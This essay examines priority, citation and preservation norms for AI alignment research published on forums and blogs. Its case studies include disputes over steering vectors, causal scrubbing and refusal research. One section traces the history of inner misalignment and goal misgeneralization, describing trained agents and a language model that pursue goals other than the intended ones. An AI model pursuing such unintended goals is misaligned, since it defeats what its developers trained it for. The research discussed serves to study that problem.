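Martin Fenner launched Rogue Scholar in 2023 as an archive for science blogs. It collects posts through each blog's feed, a file that lets other programs read new posts automatically. Front Matter's *Collecting metadata for science blog posts* points out that a feed already contains the title, authors, date, address and language that an archive needs. Rogue Scholar stores the full text, registers a DOI and has the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, keep another copy.

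By June 2026 the archive held 50,000 posts from 192 blogs, as Rogue Scholar (2026) reported, and was adding about 180 a month. Nearly a third came from a single blog, *Open Access News*, which ended in 2010. Running the service costs about €4,000 a year, plus what Fenner calls "endless hours of unpaid work". He had announced a membership organisation to share the cost but said in 2026 that it had not made enough progress. This is limited support for a permanent archive, but the copies at the Internet Archive reduce the risk of losing the posts.

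LessWrong users nominated 339 posts from 2022, fewer than Rogue Scholar currently takes in over two months, so archiving a forum's best work looks feasible. A researcher's own blog would fit the service better than a forum with thousands of authors, some of whom might not want a permanent copy of everything they wrote.

A DOI also makes citations easier to count. Rogue Scholar (2025) introduced a service that tracks scholarly citations of its posts with the same methods others use for papers. Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research in the news and on social media, can connect those mentions to a work only if the tags of its page include a unique identifier (Altmetric, *Required metadata for content tracking*). Such services can't easily count discussion of a forum post that has no identifier, even if people discuss it just as much.

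Authors don't have to wait for their forum. They can upload a PDF of a post to Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, or to the Open Science Framework (OSF), and get a DOI there. Monperrus recommends a repository such as Zenodo or arXiv over writing tags by hand. Each of these remedies secures different things:

| Remedy | Findable in Google Scholar | Citable | Permanent | Unchanged |
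|---|---|---|---|---|
| BibTeX button | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google Scholar tags | Probably | Helps | No | No |
| DOI that leads to the live post | Helps a little | Yes | If someone updates the address | No |
| Copy in a repository, with a DOI | Often | Yes | While the repository lasts | Yes |
| Snapshot at the Internet Archive | No | Yes | While the Internet Archive lasts | Yes |

Arbital was a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its pages on alignment. After its developers stopped work on it, the LessWrong team imported its public content into LessWrong. The explanations survived because people who valued them also ran a site that could host them. An obscure blog is less likely to be preserved this way. A paper that cites an Arbital page by its original address still depends on a working redirect, because importing the text doesn't update citations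 that have already been published.

### When the post changes after someone cites it

A working link can also lead to text that the author edited after the post's date. Suppose that in November, after reading the university group's paper, Mara adds a paragraph to her June post explaining that the drift gets worse when overseers have the same habits. The post still carries its June date, so a reader in December may credit her with a finding she took from the paper and think the university group failed to cite her. Mara may only have wanted to keep her post up to date.

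Corrections cause the opposite problem. If a paper criticises a mistake in a post and the post's author then fixes it without saying so, the criticism looks unfair to anyone who checks the post. Authors can avoid both problems by noting and dating each substantial change. Many forum writers do this, but they have to remember to.

The EA Forum stores earlier versions of a post. *You can now import posts directly from Google docs* describes an improved version history that lets an author load an old text into the editor without changing the live page. This protects authors against their own mistakes, but to judge priority, other people also need to see the old text, preferably in a copy the author can't alter.

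The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine provides such copies. It saves snapshots of public web pages and gives each one its own dated address. Its crawlers don't visit every page and may reach a post only after it has changed, but anyone can use the service to save a page immediately. Mara could have saved her post the day she published it, or the university group could have saved it the day they read it and put the snapshot's address beside the live link in their reference list.

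## What counts as publishing first

A snapshot can show that a text was public on a given day, but people still have to agree on which day counts. An idea may have at least four dates: when someone first wrote it down in private, and when it first appeared in a forum post, in a preprint, and in a reviewed publication.

Suppose other people besides Mara thought of blind-spot drift. Ines, a student, described it in an email to a friend two months before Mara wrote her shared document, but didn't post about it until the autumn. A company team also thought of it independently, ran an experiment and sent a paper straight to a conference. The university group got the idea from Mara's post.

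| | Private statement | Forum post | Preprint | Reviewed publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | January 2025 | November 2025 | – | – |
| Mara | March 2025 | June 2025 | – | – |
| University group | July 2025 | – | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Company team | May 2025 | – | January 2026 | December 2025 |

Ines was first in private, Mara on a forum, the university group on a preprint server and the company team in a reviewed publication, so all four could truthfully say they were first.

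Ines's email doesn't earn her priority, because it wasn't public. Nobody could use or check what she wrote, and if private notes counted, researchers could keep their ideas to themselves and still claim them later. The email still helps her, because it shows that she didn't copy Mara.

A person has priority for a claim if they were the first to state it in a public text whose date others can verify. Priority therefore depends on the exact claim. Mara was the first to publish the conjecture that mistakes would move to where overseers rarely look, and a way to test it. The university group was the first to publish evidence that this happens. The company team has priority for neither, even though its paper was the first to pass review. If that paper also contained a fix for the drift, the team would have priority for the fix.

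### What the conferences require

Conference rules on prior art and concurrent work determine which earlier work reviewers may hold against a submission, but conferences don't decide who was first. The rules differ among the three largest machine learning conferences.

NeurIPS (2026) treats papers that "appeared online after March 1st, 2026" as contemporaneous, and reviewers may not reject a submission because of a comparison with them. It still asks authors to cite and discuss such papers and compare results where feasible. A paper that influenced the authors counts as prior work whatever its date, and a submission very similar to contemporaneous work gets extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit. arXiv papers count the same as published ones. If a date is unclear, the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, decides.

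Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors need not discuss works "made public less than two months before the full-paper submission deadline", unless a work shares an author with the submission. For the 2026 conference, that deadline was 28 January. Authors must still cite any work they have used. If a paper misses relevant earlier work, ICML asks reviewers to consider whether including it would change the paper's conclusions, and accepts that some omissions are minor.

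ICLR requires the least of authors. For its 2026 conference, it counted the two months from publication at a peer-reviewed venue, so authors didn't have to compare their work with papers published on or after 24 July 2025. arXiv is not such a venue, so they also didn't have to compare their work with a paper available only there, however old. ICLR strongly encouraged them to cite such papers if they knew of them. Reviewers could point out a missing comparison but could not reject the submission for it.

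None of these rules mentions blog or forum posts. The NeurIPS handbook mentions personal websites and social media only as places where authors may post a preprint without breaking the rules on anonymous review. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to work that appeared six months before a deadline.

| Conference | Preprint, six months old | Forum post, six months old |
|---|---|---|
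| NeurIPS 2026 | Prior work | Unclear, since the rule is about "papers" |
| ICML 2026 | Prior work | Probably prior work, since the rule is about "works" made public |
| ICLR 2026 | No comparison required | No comparison required |

The university group read Mara's post and used her idea, so under ICML's rules it would have to cite her regardless of the date. The company team had never heard of her, and at ICLR it could leave her out without penalty, though she would still have been first.

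Submitting a paper to a conference can also give it a public date. Under its 2027 guidelines, ICLR releases all submissions, including rejected ones, with their authors' names after the decisions. NeurIPS makes rejected papers public only if their authors opt in.

### The steering-vector dispute

In May 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues posted a method on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for steering GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model, by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. To get the vector, they ran the model on "Love" and "Hate" and took the difference between the activations. When they added five times this difference at one layer as the model continued "I hate you because", it called the person wonderful rather than a coward.

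Many readers were enthusiastic. Thomas Kwa called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, though he later ranked training on human feedback higher. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked for a more thorough related-work section. He had spent many minutes looking for a comparison with *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a December 2022 paper by Ludwig Schmidt and others, and found one sentence in a footnote.

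Task arithmetic changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers train a model further on a particular task (fine-tuning), then subtract the old weights from the new ones. They can add the difference to a model's weights to strengthen a behaviour or subtract it to weaken one. Both methods change a model's behaviour by doing arithmetic on its numbers.

Hendrycks's complaint was partly mistaken, because he had taken a formatting break for the end of the related-work section and thought it mentioned only two works. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, counted about ten, and the authors put the total at 14, some of them in footnotes. Hendrycks accepted the correction but still wanted a fuller comparison. Habryka objected that a recent paper Hendrycks had co-written covered related work in what was basically a list. Hendrycks replied that the depth of a comparison should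 depend on how closely related the works are. He thought that if the main difference was that one team changed activations and the other changed weights, readers needed a conceptual comparison and preferably experiments.

The authors replied that their method was very different because it left the weights unchanged and needed no fine-tuning. Another commenter added that it therefore used far less data and computing power. Hendrycks asked whether this made it perform worse, and the commenter agreed that it would be sensible to test this directly, for example on making text less toxic.

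Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, couldn't tell at first whether the method was basically the same as task arithmetic. He then spent about an hour writing a longer assessment. He thought Hendrycks had focused too much on the task arithmetic paper, and that the closest precedents were studies of activation vectors in computer vision models. He saw changing weights and changing activations as variations on one idea, and concluded that Turner's team had adapted well-explored ideas to a use that interested them. He objected to the phrase "a new way of interacting with LLMs" because it could mislead readers who didn't know the earlier work.

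Both sides had a point. The post cited work in most of the areas Steinhardt listed, and he acknowledged that it was more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong. But a reader could see all 14 citations and still not know how much was new. The post now has a much narrower claim near the top: earlier work had already steered a language model by adding activation vectors, but this was the first to do so without using an optimisation process to find them. There would have been less to argue about if the original post had been this specific.

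A LessWrong moderator suggested treating a post as a journal submission rather than a finished paper, with commenters pointing out missing references as reviewers would. Something like this happened when the authors moved references out of the footnotes and added a paragraph on task arithmetic. Turner also expected Steinhardt's comment to improve their upcoming paper. The team later announced in *ActAdd: Steering Language Models without Optimization* that it had written up the work as a full paper with a few systematic tests.

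The comparison with journal review fails because reviewers usually see a submission before its readers do, while people had already praised the steering post by the time anyone discussed what was new in it. There was also no editor who could require the experiment Hendrycks wanted. A similar argument followed in 2024 over research on how models refuse requests.

### Should only the arXiv date count?

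The task arithmetic paper came out five months before the steering post, and the dispute was about whether they contained the same idea, not which came first. However, one commenter pointed out that users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had been combining model weights in the same way as the paper since October 2022, two months before it came out.

Hendrycks replied that papers take months to write, so it wasn't obvious who had been first in every sense. He argued that the usual standard was the date a full-length paper first appeared on arXiv, because otherwise everyone would race to post snippets before doing careful science. In this case, the rule would have taken priority away from the Stable Diffusion users and made no difference to Turner's team.

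Hendrycks's stated reason is the fourth premise below, but the rule seems to need the other three as well:

1. Priority should go to whoever first publishes a claim with enough support for others to assess it.
2. Full-length papers provide this support, and shorter or less formal texts usually don't.
3. arXiv reliably records when a paper appeared.
4. If snippets counted, researchers would rush to post them instead of doing careful work.
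5. Priority should therefore go to whoever first puts a full-length paper on arXiv.

The first premise is plausible for experimental results. If someone announces that a method works but gives no data, other researchers have little reason to believe it. For a conjecture, though, it requires evidence that the author doesn't claim to have.

The second premise describes most posts fairly, but not the steering post, which was longer than many papers, reported failures as well as successes, and came with code that readers could run. arXiv doesn't check whether a paper's claims are well supported, so a weak paper there would count as publishing first even though a careful post would not.

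The third premise is hard to dispute. arXiv's coverage is a bigger problem, because arXiv now accepts computer science position papers only after peer review, so they can't get an early date there.

Researchers rushing out thin posts to claim priority is a real danger, but denying credit for posts mostly shifts the rush to arXiv, where a thin paper is just as easy to put out. It may also encourage secrecy, because an author who gets no credit for a post has less reason to share the work before the paper is finished. Other people may spend those months repeating it.

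Mara's post is a conjecture without results. Under the arXiv rule, the university group would have priority for both the idea and the evidence, even though it took the idea from her. The rule fails here because it treats having an idea and confirming it as one achievement. Mara would probably also struggle to get a paper without results into a conference. For 2026, NeurIPS created a "Concept & Feasibility" category for highly novel ideas too big to validate in one paper, but even there authors must support their claims strongly.

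Interim reports are a harder case. Suppose the company team had posted results from two small models in August, while its experiments on large models were still running. The university group's October preprint covers both sizes, so the arXiv rule would give that group priority for everything. It would be fairer to give the company team priority for the small models, provided its post described the experiment well enough for someone else to repeat it.

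The same thing could have happened to the steering work, which appeared on arXiv as a preprint only after the post had been public for months. If another team had uploaded a paper on the same method in the meantime, the rule would wrongly have counted that team as first, even though anyone could already have run the original code.

The rule works much better for a post that its author edits later, like Mara's June post with its November addition. An edited arXiv paper would have a new version with a new date. The steering post has changed too, and people who read only the current text may wonder why Hendrycks had trouble finding the comparison.

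A better rule would date each claim from the earliest public version that contains it, on any site, and treat the evidence for the claim as a separate contribution. This keeps the best feature of the arXiv rule, its reliance on dated versions, but also counts work published elsewhere. It is harder to apply because someone has to read both texts and decide whether they make the same claim, though Steinhardt and Turner's team had to do that anyway.

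### Flag-planting and the value of being first

Flag-planting means publishing a quick, incomplete note mainly to claim priority. If any public text can count as publishing first, a researcher could post fifty one-line guesses about how models might fail, then claim priority when someone else confirms one.

Dating claims separately makes this less rewarding, since a note gets priority only for what it states. A guess that models may behave badly under weak oversight would get almost no credit, whereas Mara's was specific enough to test. Some specific guesses also take little effort, so the problem doesn't disappear, but their authors would get credit only for guessing, not for the discovery.

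ICML, a peer-reviewed conference, is trying to discourage "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on the same theme. It now treats all of an author's submissions to the same conference as prior work for one another. The arXiv rule doesn't prevent this slicing, because each slice can be a full-length paper.

Researchers race because the first to make a discovery is rewarded far more than the second. The philosopher Michael Strevens defended this arrangement in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), treating rewards as a way of distributing researchers among different approaches to the same goal. He argued that in much of science, society gains a great deal from the first success and little from any later one, so giving nearly all the credit to the first discoverer ties the reward to the benefit.

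Some invented numbers show how this works. Two teams are trying to find the same cure by different methods. One has a 60% chance of success and the other 30%, and their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

0.6 + 0.3 − (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.72.

If every success earns one unit of credit, the teams can expect 0.9 units between them, of which 0.18 is credit for a second discovery of a cure society already has. If only the first success earns credit, the expected total is 0.72, the same as the expected benefit. A researcher deciding which team to join then has to consider the risk that the other team will find the cure first and make the work redundant. According to Strevens, this leads researchers to spread out across the approaches more efficiently than they would if every success earned the same credit.

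His argument justifies a large reward for whoever delivers most of the benefit. With a bare conjecture, that may be the people who test it, so the argument supports flag-planting less than it might seem to. The Stable Diffusion users and the task arithmetic paper could both deserve credit on these grounds, because a working trick and a systematic study of it are useful in different ways.

In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), Felipe Romero objected that Strevens's defence assumes the first finding is reliable. If many published findings fail to replicate, a second success is valuable because it helps people judge whether to believe the first. A system that gives almost no credit for it discourages the checking that science needs.

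This objection seems especially strong for unreviewed forum posts and preprints. The conferences' rules on concurrent work help a little, since a team that comes second by a few weeks can still publish, but they don't help the company team much. That team found the same effect as the university group and published two months after the group's preprint, without knowing of it. Under a strict priority rule it would get almost no credit, though its paper may be the best reason to think that blind-spot drift is real.

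## Rediscovery, renaming and missing citations

Readers who knew only that the company team published last might suspect it of copying Mara or the university group. Copying is one of several reasons a later text may contain an earlier idea without citing it, and evidence often helps to distinguish between these reasons.

### Five kinds of overlap

Independent rediscovery means reaching an idea without knowing that someone else has already published it. Concurrent work is so close in date that nobody expects either side to have built on the other. Renaming an idea means presenting it under a new term, and extending it means adding something, such as an experiment or a wider definition. In a knowing omission, authors know of relevant earlier work but don't cite it.

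One paper can fit several of these descriptions. Whether it is concurrent depends on dates, whether it renames or extends an idea depends on its content, and whether it is a rediscovery or a knowing omission depends on what its authors knew. For example, the university group renamed Mara's idea "overseer-conditional error" and extended it by testing it.

| Kind | Evidence for it | What can mislead |
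|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Dated notes from before the earlier publication, no contact between the authors | A missing citation, which fits a knowing omission equally well |
| Concurrent work | First public versions a few weeks or months apart | The date of a reviewed version that came out long after the preprint |
| Renaming | Every case that fits one term also fits the other | Definitions that differ only in wording |
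| Extension | A citation and a specific statement of what is new | A long reference list with no comparison |
| Knowing omission | Emails, conversations, the authors' own admission | The assumption that people never forget work they know |

The company team wrote its idea down a month before Mara's post, but even that doesn't quite prove the team had the idea independently, since one of the nine people who saw her shared document might have talked about it.

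A citation is good evidence that a paper's authors knew of the earlier work. If there is no citation, they may never have seen it, or they may have forgotten it, run out of space or hidden it. Acknowledgements, shared co-authors and the authors' reaction when somebody sends them a link to the earlier work can narrow down the explanation.

Readers can check whether a new term only renames an older one by looking for a case that fits one term but not the other. If there is no such case, the term is only a new name, which can still be useful if its authors say which term it replaces.

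### From optimization daemons to goal misgeneralization

Training a model to do something doesn't guarantee that the model will end up aiming at it. Alignment researchers have discussed versions of this worry under at least six names. Early sources that later papers cite include Yudkowsky's Arbital page on "optimization daemons" and an essay on Christiano's blog, both from 2016.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), released as both a preprint and a series of forum posts, introduced the vocabulary that most people now use. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good settings of a model's weights. Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces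 a model that is also an optimiser.

Programmers then have two problems. The outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what they want. The inner alignment problem is to make the model's own objective match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues' example is an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might navigate just as well but head for the objects instead.

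"Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges the renaming in a footnote that cites Yudkowsky's page. Hubinger and his coauthors wrote there that the "optimization daemons" framework was potentially misleading and that they hoped to replace it. They also objected that the old term made the systems sound too human. They credited the use of "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" to an article by Joe Cheal, and described inner misalignment as one kind of "reward-result gap", a term from a 2018 preprint by Jan Leike and colleagues. Eight of the paper's 35 references are forum posts, blog essays or similar web pages. Its original contributions included the definition of mesa-optimizers based on internal search and a long analysis of when training might produce them.

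Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, claimed the first experimental demonstrations of a closely related failure. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. One agent learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

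They also gave a formal definition. Suppose an agent follows a path τ in a new environment. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals. Let p_dev(τ) be its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule without a goal, averaged over possible rules. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

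The researchers tried this on simulated paths through a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that reliably went to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that had mostly lost its way.

Two of the other experiments began as suggestions on the Alignment Forum. In one, from a 2020 post by Hubinger, the agent looks for cheese that is always in the upper right corner of a maze during training. In the other, from a 2019 post by Matthew Barnett, the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. After training in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, it keeps collecting keys when it already has more than enough. Langosco and colleagues cite each post when they describe its experiment, and Mara could reasonably hope for the same from the university group.

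They were also careful in claiming novelty. They wrote that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization, but traced non-academic discussions of it to 2016. They described Hubinger and colleagues' preprint and a 2019 forum post by Vladimir Mikulik as "perhaps the first" to distinguish explicitly between failures of capability and failures of goals.

In the first version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues called the problem "objective robustness failure", a term from another of Hubinger's posts. They later switched to Rohin Shah's proposed term, "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. Shah's own paper was still forthcoming, so a reader going by publication dates alone would credit Langosco and colleagues with the term, although they thank Shah for it in their acknowledgements.

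Their list of contributions also credits Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco with proposing, independently of each other, to demonstrate the failure. Had the two not been co-authors, they might have ended up in a priority dispute.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to any system that learns. On their definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if it could achieve the intended goal in a new setting but behaves as though it had a different one. In their related-work section, they list this wider definition and several new types of example as their additions to Langosco and colleagues' work. In one example, they gave a language model ten sample sums, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

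Goal misgeneralization seems to be an extension of inner misalignment that took over much of what the older term covered. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both say it is broader in one respect, since it can occur in a model that does no internal search. Langosco and colleagues add that mesa-optimisation can cause trouble without goal misgeneralization, for example when a model has the right objective but pursues it by unwanted means. By the test above, the terms therefore differ. However, Langosco and colleagues concede in a footnote that goal misgeneralization and misaligned mesa-optimisation may be equivalent if mesa-optimisation is defined broadly enough. Shah and colleagues use "inner misalignment or goal misgeneralization" for the same gap, and they call mesa-optimisation a type of goal misgeneralization. This classification is too loose, because Hubinger and colleagues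 allow for mesa-optimisers that have the right objective.

The reference lists show which earlier work each team cited:

| Earlier work | Hubinger and colleagues | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's page on optimization daemons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Christiano's 2016 essay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hubinger and colleagues' preprint | – | Yes | Yes |
| Later forum posts by Barnett, Mikulik and Hubinger | – | Yes | No |
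| Langosco and colleagues' paper | – | – | Yes |

Shah and colleagues cite two forum posts, but on other subjects. Readers can trace the idea from their paper to Barnett's post through Langosco and colleagues. Later papers may be even further removed from the post. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Shah and colleagues for goal misgeneralization and Hubinger and colleagues for outer alignment, and explains goal misgeneralization with the agent that runs to the end of the level. None of these authors seems to have hidden anything. Authors tend to cite the work they built on directly, so a forum post can drop out of the citations after two or three papers even when the first paper cited it properly.

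The dates in such a chain also need checking. Langosco and colleagues date a LessWrong wiki page called "Mesa-optimization" to February 2018, more than a year before Hubinger and colleagues said they were introducing the word. It seems more likely that somebody later renamed an older page than that people were already using the word informally. Without a snapshot from 2018, the page is weak evidence of who used the word first.

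### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Forum authors can also miss academic work. In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network. A researcher using it writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Suppose the explanation is that one part only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Inputs beginning with 5 and 8 should then be interchangeable for that part, so the researcher can replace its activations on one input with its activations on the other.

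Causal scrubbing makes many such replacements at once, wherever the explanation implies they shouldn't matter, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. In a small network that checks whether brackets balance, one explanation preserved 88% of the performance. A more detailed version preserved only 72%, which suggested some of the details were wrong.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues had been publishing on a similar approach, causal abstraction, since 2020. They also matched a simple model to parts of a network, swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the effects were as predicted. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the 2020 paper used an early version of the approach to study how language models handle negation in logical inferences. Two more papers, in 2021 and 2022, developed the theory, building on earlier proposals by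 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

The Redwood team's post compares causal scrubbing with three other lines of work but does not mention Geiger or causal abstraction. Yet it ends with a BibTeX entry and a request that readers cite the post. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, appears to be an earlier draft and makes the same three comparisons, so the omission was probably not a late cut to save space. The team thanked eight people by name, and "many others", for feedback, but the omission remained.

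From the texts alone, this looks like independent rediscovery, and one reader asked in a forum discussion whether alignment researchers had duplicated the Stanford work. A member of the Redwood team replied that they had known Geiger's work well before writing the post and thought it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. They hoped to correct the omission in a forthcoming paper.

That reply rules out rediscovery and makes a deliberate omission less likely. An author who wanted to hide an influence could have claimed never to have heard of Geiger, which would have been hard to disprove. Forgetting is a believable but slightly awkward explanation, because authors who have considered how their method differs from another have already done most of the work of writing the comparison. The team credited other people generously, including researchers who had studied a similar problem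 in GPT-2, and Christiano and Mark Xu for ideas about heuristic arguments. Most of them were close to Redwood, but the team also discussed causal tracing, a method from academia, so it wasn't ignoring academic work in general.

It is harder to say how much the methods overlap. One commenter listed four differences but considered them variations on fundamentally the same idea. For example, the method in Geiger's papers seemed to test one replacement at a time, whereas causal scrubbing made all of them together. Another commenter pointed out that a January 2023 paper by Geiger's group had removed most of the four differences. The first commenter later decided that the two methods' kinds of replacement differed more than the list suggested, though it still seemed possible that the methods would usually accept and reject the same explanations. One participant eventually linked to a full post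 comparing them.

This exchange shows why the version matters in such comparisons. Causal scrubbing looks less original beside the January 2023 paper than it was in 2022, so a fair account of what the Redwood team added compares its post with what Geiger and colleagues had published by then. In a later comment on the post, one of its authors said the core contribution was a single number that measures how good a whole explanation is. On that account, the method extended a known approach, or was at least a new variant of it, and the post was missing a citation.

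Geiger and co-authors (2025) later presented causal abstraction as a common language for interpretability methods and listed causal scrubbing among the methods it covers. The body of the Redwood post still doesn't mention Geiger, so readers who start there have to find the earlier work through the comments or later papers.

### The 2024 dispute over a post on refusal

In April 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues posted research on how language models refuse requests. Dan Hendrycks, who had taken part in the earlier steering-vector dispute, complained that it duplicated *Representation Engineering*, an October 2023 preprint he had written with Andy Zou and others. Arditi's post didn't cite the preprint.

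Arditi replied that the team had taken inspiration from *Representation Engineering* but that its work was quite distinct. He said the team had read the most relevant section carefully before writing and had concluded that it didn't contain their main result. In a message that Hendrycks posted for him, Zou answered that the experiments were extremely similar. He said that knowingly leaving out the most closely related work generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though he acknowledged that the norms for a blog post are weaker.

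Arditi's defence supported the other side's case, because it showed that his team had read the section too closely to have rediscovered the idea independently. The preprint had also been public for more than six months, too long for the later work to count as concurrent under the rules of NeurIPS or ICML. According to Hendrycks, senior members of both teams had talked about *Representation Engineering* months earlier, and so had the two lead authors.

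None of this shows that the results were the same. But if authors have to read a paper carefully to make sure that theirs is different, readers will need the same comparison, so the team's belief that its work was new was a reason to discuss the preprint rather than omit it.

Part of the charge rested on a demonstration notebook that Zou's group had published with its code. Arditi said his team hadn't known about the notebook, and that the preprint didn't report the result in question. If so, the team may have independently rediscovered something in the notebook, even though it knew the preprint. It is also odd for Hendrycks to rely on the notebook, since in 2023 he had argued that priority should depend on when a full-length paper reached arXiv. Accepting a dated notebook as prior art would mean that dated forum posts could count too.

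Hendrycks added "This should be cited" to his original comment after Arditi had answered, without marking the change, so even people who later read the whole discussion could think that Arditi had ignored a simple request for a citation and argued about duplication instead. Arditi added a note explaining this and called the request highly reasonable. Meanwhile, other users had voted one of Hendrycks's comments down to −18, and he complained that they were burying it. Votes seem a bad way to settle whether a citation is missing, since people can downvote a comment for its tone even when its facts are right.

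On 29 April the team added a related-work section that cited *Representation Engineering* and many other papers. It also removed the "Citing this work" section, to make clear that the post was an informal write-up. Arditi apologised and took responsibility for the omission. He said the team had always planned to include a related-work section in its paper. Neel Nanda, one of his co-authors, agreed publicly that the preprint was highly relevant and promised to cite it. Hendrycks wrote that this resolved the matter, provided the coverage was fair.

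They had settled only the missing citation. Arditi's team still rejected the claim that its work was "exactly the same", and Hendrycks's side didn't withdraw its claim of extreme similarity. Another researcher, who had published an earlier forum post on the subject, considered the team's work new compared with both that post and *Representation Engineering*. This opinion deserves some weight because the researcher could have claimed credit for the idea instead.

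### Must a post that asks for citations cite others?

The same researcher argued more generally that a paper should have a proper related-work section, but that people should be free to post research updates on the forums without a complete literature review. Many similar papers and posts had come out at about the same time, and a thorough survey would have taken a while.

Hendrycks agreed, provided that authors who skip the earlier literature don't expect anyone to cite their post. He argued that if they include instructions for citing it, they are presenting it as academic work and should meet academic standards. Otherwise, he said, it would make sense to post notes every day to claim priority for ideas. He thought the missing citation didn't matter much if everyone accepted that the post was a rough draft.

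This is a reasonable rule of etiquette, and it would make flag-planting less attractive, but it works less well as a rule about what later authors owe. If Arditi's post contained a new result, people who build on it should cite it whether or not the post includes citation instructions. Removing those instructions indicated how seriously readers should take the post, but it couldn't transfer credit for the result to someone else. A bad related-work section can't cancel priority either. If it could, Geiger and colleagues could justifiably ignore causal scrubbing because the Redwood team had forgotten to cite them, and readers of both groups' work would be worse off.

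The researcher's reply has a gap too. It is a good argument against requiring people to search the literature before they post, since that would mean far fewer updates on a forum. But neither Arditi's team nor Redwood's needed to search, because both had already read the work they left out and formed a view of how theirs differed. If either had explained that view in two sentences, with a link and a warning that they hadn't looked any further, the post would have stayed informal and most of the dispute would have been unnecessary.

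## Well-known laboratories and credit for outside researchers' ideas

If a famous laboratory builds on an obscure post, most people may remember the idea as the laboratory's, even if the laboratory cites the post correctly.

Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the pattern in which well-known scientists get more recognition than others for comparable work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. His account in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) is based mainly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. Merton found the laureates' testimony credible because they had benefited from the injustice they described.

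The laureates noticed the effect in joint papers, where readers remembered the famous name, and when two people made the same discovery independently. One told of a man who thought of an experiment and tried to get somebody to do it, but nobody would. Others eventually did it and won the Nobel Prize, and he became "a footnote". Another laureate, as an unknown physicist, was irritated when a famous one got all the credit for something they had both worked out. Once he was famous himself, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton saw a rough justice in this, but people who never become famous don't benefit from it.

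Complaints about laboratories often conflate three situations. Suppose a large laboratory tests Mara's blind-spot drift on its newest model. If its researchers took the idea from her post without citing it, they should add a citation. If they cite her but reporters call the drift the laboratory's discovery, the error is not in the paper, though it may be in the press release. And if nobody knew whether the drift occurred in large models, the laboratory deserves credit for finding out. Laboratories did cite outsiders in their work on activation steering and sparse autoencoders, so the dispute in those cases is mostly about public recognition and how much credit a laboratory deserves for a large-scale demonstration.

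### Golden Gate Claude and Turner's prediction

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Researchers had found a pattern in the model's activations that corresponded to the bridge and had amplified it. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, presented the demonstration as a product of its own interpretability research and mentioned no earlier work on steering. The blogger Simon Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), also credited Anthropic's research. This was accurate but would not have led his readers to other researchers' work.

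Alex Turner, whose team had posted the GPT-2 steering work in 2023, responded by returning to an even earlier post of his about one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to look for cheese. Turner's team had found that subtracting a "cheese vector" from the network's activations made it largely ignore the cheese. In the post, he conjectured that equally simple arithmetic might deeply change a model's properties without retraining. He now wanted to "claim the points I earned here".

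The post contains a dated forecast, which makes the claim easier to check than most. Turner first gave a 60% chance that the method could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, after similar vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later. In 2024 he summarised the forecast as 60% confidence that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models. This summary is slightly generous to him, because he separately warned in the original post that the method might not work well, deeply or reliably. He also said he made the prediction well before anyone used steering vectors on language models. That seems too strong, since his team's GPT-2 post acknowledges earlier work that did so. Still, he published the forecast when he had seen the technique work on only a few mazes.

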